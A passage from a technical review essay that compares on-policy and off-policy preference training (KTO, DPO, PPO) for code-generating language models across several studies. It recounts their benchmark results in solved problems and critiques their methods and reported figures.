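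The model being trained then wrote 20 programs per problem, or 50 for Evol-Instruct, at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues threw out programs that did not run. They labelled the rest good if they passed every test and bad if they failed any, and they dropped problems without a good program. In the odd-numbers example, A to C would count as good and D to G as bad. H would be thrown out because its missing bracket stops it from running.

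They trained mainly with KTO, which could use all the labelled programs, and also tried DPO on randomly matched pairs. They collected the programs once, before training, except in some runs that repeated the whole procedure.

### Four outside sources

Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure the same but had a different model write the programs. They tried two small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and two large ones, Codestral-22B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. All runs used KTO. Each figure below is the average of the pass rates on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

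| Trained model | Before training | Own programs | DeepSeek 1.3B | Qwen 1.5B | Codestral 22B | DeepSeek 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

Training on the model's own programs gave the highest score in every row, but its lead over the best outside source was only 0.3, 0.2, 2.3 and 0.2 points. All sixteen runs on outside programs also improved on the starting model. The best outside source gave 88 to 95% of the improvement from the model's own programs for three of the four models, and about half for Magicoder-DS.

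These percentages overstate the benefit of outside programs, because they are based on the best of four sources, chosen after the results were known. A developer who had to choose a source in advance would do worse. Averaged over all four sources and all four models, outside programs added 2.4 points, about 60% of the 4.0 points added by the models' own programs.

Each model's own programs came first, and that consistency is better evidence for on-policy data than the size of the smaller leads. If the source made no difference, a model's own programs would come first among five sources one time in five, and would do so for all four models one time in 625. The true chance is higher than that because the four results aren't independent. Both Magicoder models and DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct were trained from DeepSeek-Coder base models, and all four models were tested on the same benchmark problems.

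Larger sources were usually no better than small ones. For the three students from the DeepSeek family, both small sources beat both large ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B was the worst source each time. Only CodeQwen learned most from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Similarity between source and student doesn't explain this well, since the three DeepSeek students learned least from a model in their own family.

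One possible reason is that strong models write fewer failing programs, which would leave KTO with fewer bad examples. This is a guess, because *PLUM* doesn't report how many good and bad programs each source supplied, but it fits the paper's SFT results. When the researchers trained each model only to imitate its own passing programs, the averages were 78.6 for CodeQwen, 70.1 for DeepSeek-Coder, 67.1 for Magicoder-DS and 70.6 for Magicoder-S-DS. Two of these are below the starting score. For all four models, KTO on the best outside source's programs beat SFT on the model's own, so learning from failures as well as successes mattered more than whether the model had written the programs itself.

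The choice of problems also mattered. Zhang and colleagues repeated the on-policy procedure on CodeContests, the competition set, sampling more programs per problem to get as many good and bad examples as before. With KTO, Magicoder-S-DS stayed at 71.9 and Magicoder-DS slipped from 66.1 to 66.0. On the easier OSS-Instruct problems, the same two models had gained 4.1 and 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition problems are too intricate for a small model to learn much from.

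Some of the paper's printed averages are wrong. The starting and own-program columns above match the individual benchmark scores, but the paper lists an average of 77.4 for DeepSeek-Coder trained with DPO, when the four scores average 74.9. The correction puts DPO behind KTO for that model instead of ahead. An appendix lists an average of 62.2 for the StarCoder2 base model after KTO, but its scores average 48.9, which cuts KTO's lead over ordinary SFT from 15 points to less than 2. The paper prints only averages for the outside sources, so readers can't check those against individual scores.

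### Wrong programs made by machine

Zhang and colleagues also tried using each model's own passing programs as the good examples and artificial failures, made by automatically altering those programs, as the bad ones. The alterations included swapping the arguments of a function call, negating a condition, making a loop run one step too many or too few, and changing the returned value.

All four models got worse. CodeQwen fell from 76.8 to 73.9, DeepSeek-Coder from 71.8 to 69.4, Magicoder-DS from 66.1 to 61.2, and Magicoder-S-DS from 71.9 to 71.6.

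Judging by the four-program example, the effect should have been milder. Pairing the correct program A with an unlikely wrong one still raised the pass rate there, because A became more likely. But an altered program is almost identical to the good program it came from, so the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found may have made both less likely.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training needs natural mistakes, ideally the model's own, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that some of the labels were wrong. Their procedure checks that an altered program is valid Python, but not that it fails a test. Removing an unused error handler, for example, leaves a program that still works. The procedure also makes each alteration only with a certain probability, and can return the original code if the result is invalid. The bad examples may therefore include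 correct programs, and even exact copies of the good ones. Running the altered programs and keeping only those that fail would have ruled out this explanation.

### A 200% gain of less than one point

*PLUM* gives many of its results as relative gains, which become very large when the starting score is close to zero. Its LiveCodeBench table includes OpenCodeInterpreter-DS, another model built on DeepSeek-Coder:

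| LiveCodeBench problems | Before | After KTO | Change in points | Change as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 49.6% | 45.8% | −3.8 | −7.7% |
| Medium | 9.9% | 13.7% | +3.8 | +38.4% |
| Hard | 0.4% | 1.2% | +0.8 | +200% |
| All | 21.9% | 22.3% | +0.4 | +1.8% |

The gain on medium problems and the loss on easy ones are the same size in points, but the percentage printed for the gain is five times the one for the loss. The change on hard problems is the smallest in points but has by far the largest printed percentage.

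That 200% is based on very few programs. The benchmark's paper, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), lists 123 hard problems collected by the end of May 2024 and samples ten programs for each, or 1,230 in total. At that size, 0.4% is about five passing programs and 1.2% is about fifteen, and all fifteen could come from two problems. These counts are approximate because Zhang and colleagues don't state which release they used or how many programs they sampled.

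The abstract reports gains of up to 4.8% on the standard benchmarks and 11.8% on LiveCodeBench, but these are percentage points, whereas the table gives relative increases. Magicoder-DS made both gains. Its overall LiveCodeBench score rose from 14.0 to 25.8, which the table lists as an 83.9% increase. The other four models gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

### Two models that swap their data

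Miao and colleagues used a simpler design. They collected problems and tests from the internet, including the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, so their labels did not depend on GPT-4. Each model wrote eight programs per problem. The researchers ran the programs on the tests and randomly picked one that passed and one that failed, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They then trained with DPO for one pass over the data.

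For the comparison of sources, they built one dataset from CodeQwen1.5 7B's programs and another from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's. Each model trained once on its own dataset and once on the other's:

| Trained model and benchmark | Before | Own programs | Other model's programs | Lead of own programs | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen, MBPP | 78.3 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| CodeQwen, MBPP+ | 66.7 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
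| CodeQwen, HumanEval | 82.9 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| CodeQwen, HumanEval+ | 77.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 3.0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 74.3 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 3.0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 65.1 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 3.7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 76.8 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | 70.7 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 6 |

The last column converts each gap into a number of benchmark problems. The model gave one answer per problem, always taking the most probable next token, so every score should correspond to a whole number of solved problems. Miao and colleagues describe MBPP as a set of 500 problems, but 78.3% of 500 is 391.5. All their MBPP scores match whole numbers of problems out of 378, the number of tasks Liang and colleagues count in MBPP+.

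In all eight comparisons, models scored higher when trained on their own programs. But HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse the problems from HumanEval and MBPP, so these are not eight independent results. For CodeQwen, the lead was two to five problems. CodeQwen gained an average of 3.7 points from its own programs and 2.2 from DeepSeek-Coder's, so the outside data gave about 60% as much improvement as its own programs, the same share as the typical outside source in *PLUM*.

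DeepSeek-Coder gained 2.3 points when trained on its own programs and lost 0.6 when trained on CodeQwen's. Miao and colleagues therefore warn that off-policy data may harm a model, but the drop is small. After training on CodeQwen's programs, DeepSeek-Coder solved three fewer problems than before on MBPP, four fewer on MBPP+ and two fewer on HumanEval+, but one more on HumanEval.

Training each model on both its own programs and the other's shows whether one dataset is better for both models, which an experiment with a single outside source cannot show. Each model learned more from its own programs, including DeepSeek-Coder, even though CodeQwen was the stronger model before training. This is hard to explain by the quality of the passing programs alone, the factor that Pan and colleagues emphasise.

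As in *PLUM*, supervised fine-tuning worked much less well than preference training. Fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone lowered CodeQwen's average from 76.3 to 74.1 and DeepSeek-Coder's from 71.7 to 70.5.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) points in the same direction. It used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on each kind of data. On coding questions, on-policy data gave a win rate 7.0 points higher than off-policy data, measured against GPT-4 Turbo's answers and corrected for length. On creative writing, it was 2.9 points lower. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, so it doesn't show how many more programs would pass their tests.

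### What changed along with the source

In both studies, changing the model that wrote the programs also changed which problems entered the data. Suppose CodeQwen solves a problem half the time and DeepSeek-Coder solves it 2% of the time. Eight attempts will then produce a preference pair 99% of the time for CodeQwen but only 15% of the time for DeepSeek-Coder. Each model's own dataset is therefore weighted towards problems of suitable difficulty for that model, while the other model's dataset will include some that are too easy or too hard for it.

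*PLUM* has the same difficulty because it drops problems for which the source wrote no passing program, so a weak source loses more problems than a strong one. Training on a model's own programs could have worked better because the programs were familiar to the model, because they covered a better selection of problems, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to keep only problems for which every source gave usable programs, and use the same number of good and bad programs from each.

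Neither study does this. They also don't match programs for length or style, or control how similar the passing and failing programs are. Neither reports repeated training runs, an omission that matters most for leads of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

The two studies got opposite results for DeepSeek-Coder. In *PLUM*, programs from other models raised its average by 2.2 to 4.2 points, while in Miao and colleagues' swap experiment they lowered it slightly. The experiments differ in the training method, the source model, the problems and the tests. Miao and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could make unfamiliar data more disruptive. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because *PLUM* trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA). Off-policy training can evidently help this model under some conditions, so the harm that Miao and colleagues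 saw isn't a general consequence of it.

### Training with only the model's own tests

In *PLUM*'s on-policy runs, the model being trained wrote the programs and GPT-4 wrote the tests. If the model writes nineteen wrong programs and one right one, the tests show it which one is right, which it might not have been able to work out alone. This doesn't bias the comparison of sources, because programs from every source were checked with tests made in the same way, but *PLUM* can't show how far a model would improve without help from a stronger one.

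In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that help. For each instruction, the model writes several programs and several tests, and the researchers run every program against every test. However, many of the tests are wrong. In a dataset that StarCoder2-15B-Instruct had written and filtered using its own tests, only 48% of the programs passed tests from a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

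The method deals with this by looking for agreement. Take programs A, D and E from the odd-numbers example, and suppose the model also writes three tests, the last of which has the wrong answer (it should be 9):

| Program | [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12 | [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0 | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 15 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| D (adds every odd number) | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
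| E (adds every number in an even position) | pass | fail | fail | 1 |

If the developer used only the wrong test, D would be the chosen program and A a rejected one. DSTC instead chooses the program that passes the most tests, which is A. From the tests that A passes, it takes the one that the fewest programs pass, which has answer 0. To find the program to reject, it considers the tests that at least one program fails and takes the one that the most programs pass, which has answer 12. Of the programs that fail this test, it rejects the one that passes the fewest tests overall. Only D fails it, so DSTC rejects D.

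DSTC then joins each program to its selected test with a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test. The chosen text is now A with a test it passes, and the rejected text is D with a test it fails. The sentence would be true of the chosen text and false of the rejected one even if one of the tests were wrong.

Liu and colleagues used tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to check the pairs that the self-written tests had ranked. The chosen program was correct in 51.9% of pairs and the rejected one in 16.7%. In 36.9% of pairs, the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed, up from 26.2% without the method. These figures imply that both programs passed in 15.0% of pairs and both failed in 46.4%, and that the self-written tests ranked a wrong program above a correct one in only 1.7%.

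DSTC still gave a small improvement. Liu and colleagues trained StarCoder2-15B-Instruct and averaged eight scores, two each on HumanEval and MBPP and four on BigCodeBench. The average was 47.5 before this training. With DPO, it rose to 47.8 using ordinary pairs from self-written tests and to 49.2 using DSTC's pairs. With KTO, ordinary data lowered it to 45.2, including a drop of 9.2 points on HumanEval, while DSTC's data raised it to 49.3. Most of the benefit came from the selection. With DPO, the average was 48.7 using the selection alone and 48.0 using the attached tests alone. DeepSeek-Coder-33B also improved, from 53.2 to 54.7, although one of its BigCodeBench scores fell by a point.

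StarCoder2's instructions, programs and tests all came from its own model family, so its training was about as close to unaided improvement as preference training on code gets. On the four benchmarks that *PLUM* used, KTO with DSTC added 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.8 when *PLUM* trained models on their own programs in the source comparison. GPT-4's tests may explain the gap, but the two studies also trained different models on different problems. Liu and colleagues did not train on another model's programs, so their results don't show whether on-policy data still does better when the tests are this unreliable.

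## A 2026 experiment that tested each function separately

In the 2024 experiments, changing the source of the programs also changed which problems entered the training data. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, came closer to changing only the source. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B once on its own programs and once on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, starting from the same problems and tests both times. This is a side experiment in a paper about Step-KTOder, a training method that labels each function in a program as well as the whole program.

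### How the functions get their labels

Functions are the named pieces of code that make up a program. A failing program may have only one faulty function, but ordinary KTO lowers the probability of the whole program. Step-KTOder also takes into account which functions work.

The researchers took problems with reference solutions from APPS and from TACO, another collection of programming problems. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrote each solution as several functions, and the researchers kept the 5,018 rewritten solutions that still passed the original tests. The larger model then generated test inputs for each function, and the researchers ran the reference version on these inputs to get the expected outputs. About 83% of the testable functions got at least one valid test.

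Next, the researchers removed the code inside every function, leaving its name, inputs and description. The model being trained filled in this outline eight times per problem, at temperature 0.4. The researchers used the original tests to label each completed program as passing or failing. To label a function, they placed it in the reference solution and ran the function's tests there, so that mistakes elsewhere in the model's program could not affect the result. They kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem.

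The odd-numbers problem could be split into three functions. Suppose that the model fills them in like this:

| Part of the program | Task | What the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | Return the numbers in even positions | Counts positions from one | fail |
| Function 2 | Return the odd numbers in a list | Correct | pass |
| Function 3 | Call the other two and add up the result | Correct | pass |
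| Whole program | Add the odd numbers in even positions | Adds the wrong numbers | fail |

The training loss adds a KTO term for the whole program to the average of similar terms for its functions:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{1-\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,[\,s-z\,]\big)}_{\text{whole program}}\;+\;\lambda_{\text{step}}\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(1-\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,[\,s_i-z_i\,]\big)\Big)}_{\text{functions with tests}}
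$$

As before, $s$ is the program's log-ratio, and $s_i$ is the part of it that comes from function $i$. The terms $z$ and $z_i$ are estimates of how far the model has drifted. Each sign is plus for a pass and minus for a failure, and $n$ is the number of functions. The weight $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is 1 in the main runs. If a program has fewer than two labeled functions, training uses only the whole-program term.

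At the start of training, all the log-ratios and drift estimates are zero, which makes it easy to compare the two terms. In a program with three tested functions, each function's term has a third of the whole program's effect on that function's code. If ordinary KTO's effect counts as 1, with a plus sign for making the code more likely, the totals are:

| | Function passed | Function failed |
|---|---|---|
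| Whole program passed | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| Whole program failed | −0.67 | −1.33 |

When a program fails, the complete loss makes its correct functions less likely too, at half the strength it applies to the faulty one. When a program passes, a faulty function in it still becomes more likely, but less so than under ordinary KTO. Nechnech and colleagues describe their method as penalising only the faulty function, which is true of the function term but not of the complete loss.

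### The source swap in solved problems

The paper gives its scores as fractions. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024). For LiveCodeBench, Nechnech and colleagues used the problems added in the fourth and fifth releases. The third release had 612 problems and the fifth had 880, so those two releases added 268. Each LiveCodeBench score in the source comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 268.

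The table below gives the number of problems DeepSeek-Coder solved before training and after each run. "KTO" means labels for whole programs only, and "Step" means Step-KTOder.

| Benchmark (problems) | Before | KTO, own programs | KTO, Qwen's programs | Step, own programs | Step, Qwen's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164) | 131 | 130 | 132 | 131 | 132 |
| HumanEval+ (164) | 117 | 119 | 120 or 121 | 120 | 120 or 121 |
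| MBPP (378) | 282 | 283 | 283 | 285 | 284 |
| MBPP+ (378) | 242 | 242 | 242 | 245 | 245 |
| BigCodeBench Full (1,140) | 390 | 396 | 393 | 396 | 396 |
| BigCodeBench Hard (148) | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench (268) | 34 | 34 | 30 | 35 | 34 |

The uncertain entries come from a printed HumanEval+ score of 0.735, which falls between 120 and 121 solved problems.

Nechnech and colleagues report that off-policy training degrades both methods on BigCodeBench Hard, but the difference is one problem for each. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder solved four fewer problems with KTO and one fewer with Step-KTOder when trained on Qwen's programs instead of its own. On HumanEval, it solved two more with KTO and one more with Step-KTOder when trained on Qwen's programs.

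Four of the benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench Full and LiveCodeBench) have no problems in common. Before training, the model solved 783 of their 1,950 problems, and no training run added more than 13. With KTO, it solved 791 after training on its own programs and 785 or 786 after training on Qwen's. With Step-KTOder, it solved 796 after training on its own programs and 795 or 796 after training on Qwen's.

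### Could the difference be chance?

Each result in the swap comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated training with three random seeds only for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With KTO, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 problems on BigCodeBench Hard and 1.6 on LiveCodeBench, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If DeepSeek-Coder varies as much, two KTO runs on identical data would often differ by two problems on LiveCodeBench and occasionally by four, the size of the largest gap among the fourteen comparisons in the swap.

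LiveCodeBench scores can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to the source of the training programs. When the researchers gave failing programs 2.5 times their usual weight, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 13 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 34, while its other six scores barely changed.

Part of the variation can come from the evaluation. Nechnech and colleagues ran their models with a program called vLLM and always took the most probable next token, which should make the answers repeatable. But according to the BigCodeBench instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, vLLM's results can change with its version and with how many problems it processes at once. Time limits can also shift scores by up to half a point, or slightly more than one problem out of 268, according to the LiveCodeBench instructions.

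The evidence that Step-KTOder improves on KTO is stronger, because the researchers repeated that comparison with three seeds. Step-KTOder beat KTO on both hard benchmarks every time, by an average of about two problems on BigCodeBench Hard and four on LiveCodeBench. The reported percentages still make small individual gains look large. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, an 11.5% improvement on BigCodeBench Hard means solving ten problems instead of nine.

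### The explanation from noisy log-ratios

Nechnech and colleagues suggest that another model's programs weaken KTO by making the log-ratios noisy and poorly calibrated. They think Step-KTOder is affected less because a function is shorter than a whole program and accumulates less noise.

However, the software computes the log-ratio directly from the two models' probabilities rather than estimating it, and the log-ratio starts at zero whoever wrote the program. KTO's drift estimate is a more plausible source of error. It represents the average log-ratio over programs that the current model would write, so calculating it from another model's programs could bias it. The researchers don't report log-ratios or drift estimates for the two datasets, so their explanation remains untested.

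It also doesn't explain the slightly higher HumanEval scores, which Nechnech and colleagues attribute to a broader range of problems in Qwen's data. If they are right, the swap also changed the training problems somewhat. Both models attempted the same list, but their pass rates determined which problems supplied passing and failing examples, as in the 2024 experiments. The amount of data was probably similar, since DeepSeek-Coder's attempts supplied 6,573 training examples and Qwen's supplied 6,422 for its own training.

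### Another model's outline

Even DeepSeek-Coder's "own" programs followed an outline from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had already divided each problem into functions and specified what each function should do. DeepSeek-Coder might write different programs if given only the problem.

The shared outline probably also made the two models' programs more alike. Both models had to use the same functions with the same inputs, whereas in the 2024 experiments each model chose its own program structure. Swapping the source may therefore have had less effect here than it would when models write freely.

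Nechnech and colleagues added all 5,018 rewritten reference solutions to the Qwen models' training data as passing examples, which made up about 44% of each dataset. They left these solutions out for DeepSeek-Coder, citing the source swap as evidence that adding off-policy data harms that model. But the swap replaced DeepSeek-Coder's programs with those of a 3-billion-parameter model, so it did not test adding reference solutions, which could have had a different effect.

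### Target-DPO

Nechnech and colleagues also compared Step-KTOder with Target-DPO, which uses only off-policy programs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, had GPT-4o write programs and tests, then debug each failing program for up to five rounds. If a program eventually passed, its final version became the chosen program and an earlier version the rejected one. Filtering left 59,000 pairs.

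The two programs in such a pair are often nearly identical, so ordinary DPO both raises and lowers the probability of much of the same code. Target-DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen program but lowers the probability of only those lines in the rejected program that differ. When Wu and colleagues trained CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat on these pairs, ordinary DPO lowered its average score from 49.3 to 47.0, while Target-DPO raised it to 52.5. Both runs used the same programs from the same source.

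Nechnech and colleagues found that Target-DPO did worse than Step-KTOder on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. With Target-DPO, the model still solved 16 problems on BigCodeBench Hard, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 34 to 30. With Step-KTOder, it solved 19 problems and scored 35. This is weak evidence against off-policy data, because the two methods also differ in their labels, training problems and loss. Nechnech and colleagues also trained Target-DPO with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0000005, whereas Wu and colleagues had trained all the parameters of their 7-billion-parameter models at a rate twenty times as high.

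With those original settings, Target-DPO improved a related model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5, much more. The model went from 23 to 33 solved problems on the "Complete" version of BigCodeBench Hard and from 15 to 26 on the "Instruct" version. Step-KTOder added at most four solved problems on BigCodeBench Hard for any model that Nechnech and colleagues tested.

### How reliable the function labels were

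To check the function tests, Nechnech and colleagues planted faults in the reference functions, such as a reversed comparison or a changed constant. The tests caught 92.6% of almost 28,000 altered functions. Some of the others may still have worked correctly, so the tests may have missed fewer real faults than this figure suggests. But the model's own mistakes may be harder to catch than these simple changes. One wrong program for a problem about matching pairs of shoes had both its functions labeled as passing because the only test left for its main function used an empty list.

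The researchers also replaced the failing functions with the reference versions in failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of passing functions repaired 1.2%, and replacing functions at random repaired 32.9%. The labels therefore identified the cause of most failures, which a single label for the whole program cannot do.

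Some programs passed overall even though they contained a function that failed. DeepSeek-Coder's training data had 1,428 such cases, although the researchers had preferred passing programs whose functions all passed. In one task-scheduling program, a function could return too small a number for some inputs, but the original tests did not expose the mistake.

Other conflicts may be false alarms. The instructions for generating tests asked for unusual inputs such as empty lists, and the reference function's output became the only accepted answer. A function could fail such a test by handling the input differently, even if the complete program never gives it that input. The conflicts still seemed useful in training. When the researchers ignored them, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved two fewer problems on each of the hard benchmarks, tying with ordinary KTO on BigCodeBench Hard.

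### Replacing the tests with an AI judge

Changing the labels had the largest effect in an experiment that didn't run the functions. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, each function's code and tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass. Its predictions matched the actual results for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

The judge agreed with execution 73.2% of the time overall, on a sample with about equal numbers of passing and failing functions. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's training data, passing functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. With the same error rates, the judge would agree with execution only 64% of the time on that data, and more than half of the functions it marked as failing would be correct.

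Nechnech and colleagues then retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B using the judge's function labels. Labels for whole programs still came from running the tests.

| Benchmark | KTO, no function labels | Function labels from tests | Function labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 144 | 144 | 141 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31 | 34 | 30 |

With the judge's labels, the model solved five fewer problems on BigCodeBench Hard and four fewer on LiveCodeBench, and it did worse than with no function labels. In the source swap, using another model's programs with Step-KTOder led to one fewer solved problem on each benchmark. The two experiments trained different models, and each result comes from one run, so the sizes of these drops are only roughly comparable.

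Wrong labels would plausibly do more harm than unfamiliar programs because a wrong label makes the function term work against correct code. Training on another model's program with the right label still favours correct code, even if the effect on what the trained model writes is small. The judge marked about 52% of the correct functions as passing and 48% as failing, so the upward and downward effects on correct functions would nearly cancel at the start of training.

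Penalising failures more heavily did much less damage. When the researchers kept the labels from the tests but gave failing functions 2.5 times as much weight, the model solved one fewer problem on BigCodeBench Hard and the same number on LiveCodeBench. The judge's errors on correct functions therefore seem to have mattered more than the larger share of failing labels.

The source swap also provides some evidence that labels mattered more than the source. On all seven benchmarks, DeepSeek-Coder trained on Qwen's programs with function labels matched or beat DeepSeek-Coder trained on its own programs without them, though the differences were again only a few problems.

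Whether the example programs are correct may matter less for a model with no instruction training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to imitate GPT-4o's programs. Its average score on HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench rose from 53.3 to 63.0 with the corrected programs and to 61.0 with the faulty versions.

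## Fixed, refreshed and continuous sampling

A developer who trains a code model on its own programs must also decide how often to collect new ones. *PLUM*, the 2024 swap experiment and Step-KTOder compared training on a model's own programs with training on another model's, but used programs collected once, before training. These comparisons therefore can't show whether newer samples would have helped more.

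### PPO and DPO on competition problems

Much of the case for continuous sampling on code goes back to *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Xu, Fu and colleagues started with SFT versions of Code Llama, Meta's family of open code models, and trained them further on APPS and CodeContests with either PPO or DPO.

In PPO, the model wrote programs throughout training and received a reward of 10 for each program that passed all its tests and 0 for any other. For DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, which were labeled chosen or rejected based on the test results. The researchers call this iterative DPO. The table shows the percentage of APPS problems that each model solved within five attempts. The last column is the average across the three levels, weighted by their number of test problems (1,000, 3,000 and 1,000).

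| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT only | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 13B | SFT only | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 34B | SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
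| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

Iterative DPO lowered the score at every model size and every level. PPO improved the two larger models, especially the largest, but made the 7B model slightly worse.

On CodeContests, the researchers trained only the 34B model. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 programs, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The model solved 25 of the 165 test problems after SFT, 37 after PPO and about five after iterative DPO. A third run used ordinary DPO on the correct and incorrect solutions supplied with CodeContests, and solved none. After one pass over the data, that model was writing "many meaningless code snippets".

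A score of zero after 1,000 attempts per problem means that the model had almost stopped writing working programs. In the other experiments, off-policy data lowered scores by a point or so at worst. Something in the training probably broke down here. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both programs in a pair less likely.

DPO was also very sensitive to its starting point. With the 13B model on APPS, it scored 0.24% when the reference model had only its initial training and 12.8% when the reference model had also been through SFT. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1% in the same two cases.

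### Was iterative DPO really on-policy?

On-policy data was not enough for iterative DPO to improve the models. They got worse after training on their own programs, even though the labels came from tests that Xu and colleagues consider nearly perfect.

However, many of the chosen programs were human solutions from the dataset, because the researchers used a correct one whenever all five of the model's samples for a problem failed. The 34B model solved only 14.6% of the test problems in five attempts after SFT. It may have done better on the training problems, but most of the chosen programs could still have been human solutions. A model trained on such pairs can learn to tell a person's code from its own without learning what makes a program correct.

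It's also unclear how fresh the samples were. The paper reports that the base model wrote the five programs but doesn't give a number of rounds for code. In its chat experiments, the share of safe answers rose from 71.8% with ordinary DPO to 86.7% after one round of new samples and 99.7% after two, although the answers became less helpful.

### Other differences between PPO and DPO

The paper's own tests of PPO are the clearest evidence that fresh samples are not enough. All the PPO runs below sampled continuously from the 34B model, and each row adds one change to the row above it:

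| Training on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

An advantage measures how much better an outcome was than expected, and normalising puts the advantages on a common scale. The moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the penalty for drifting from the reference doesn't tie the trained model to its starting point. Without these changes, PPO did worse than iterative DPO at all three levels. Tuning moved PPO's introductory score by 26 points, while the gap between the best PPO run and iterative DPO was 10 points.

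DPO received less training than PPO, which ran for 16 passes over the problems, and the researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score. They stopped DPO after one pass because its performance was already getting worse. With 5,000 training problems, 16 passes produce at least 80,000 new programs, compared with 25,000 for one batch of five programs per problem. The researchers did try several batch sizes for DPO, and on the 13B model they tried three values of $\beta$, which gave scores between 12.0% and 12.6%.

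PPO's second model, the value model, predicts the final reward from a partly written program. With the settings in this experiment, PPO credits each token with roughly the difference between the actual final reward and the prediction at that point, so PPO can learn from a single program, without a pair.

DPO and PPO also have different objectives. Kim, Bai and colleagues proved that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability a policy gives to responses missing from the data. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, which the reference model gives with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second, so the loss is lowest for any policy that sometimes gives the first and never gives the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss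 as one that always gives the first. PPO can't produce that policy because its penalty rules out responses that the reference model never gives.

This is an extreme case, and gradient training on a table of logits would never reach it, because a response that starts at zero stays there. But when the researchers trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. For code, fresh sampling would help correct such a drift, because if the model starts writing a new kind of wrong program, the next batch will contain it and the tests will reject it.

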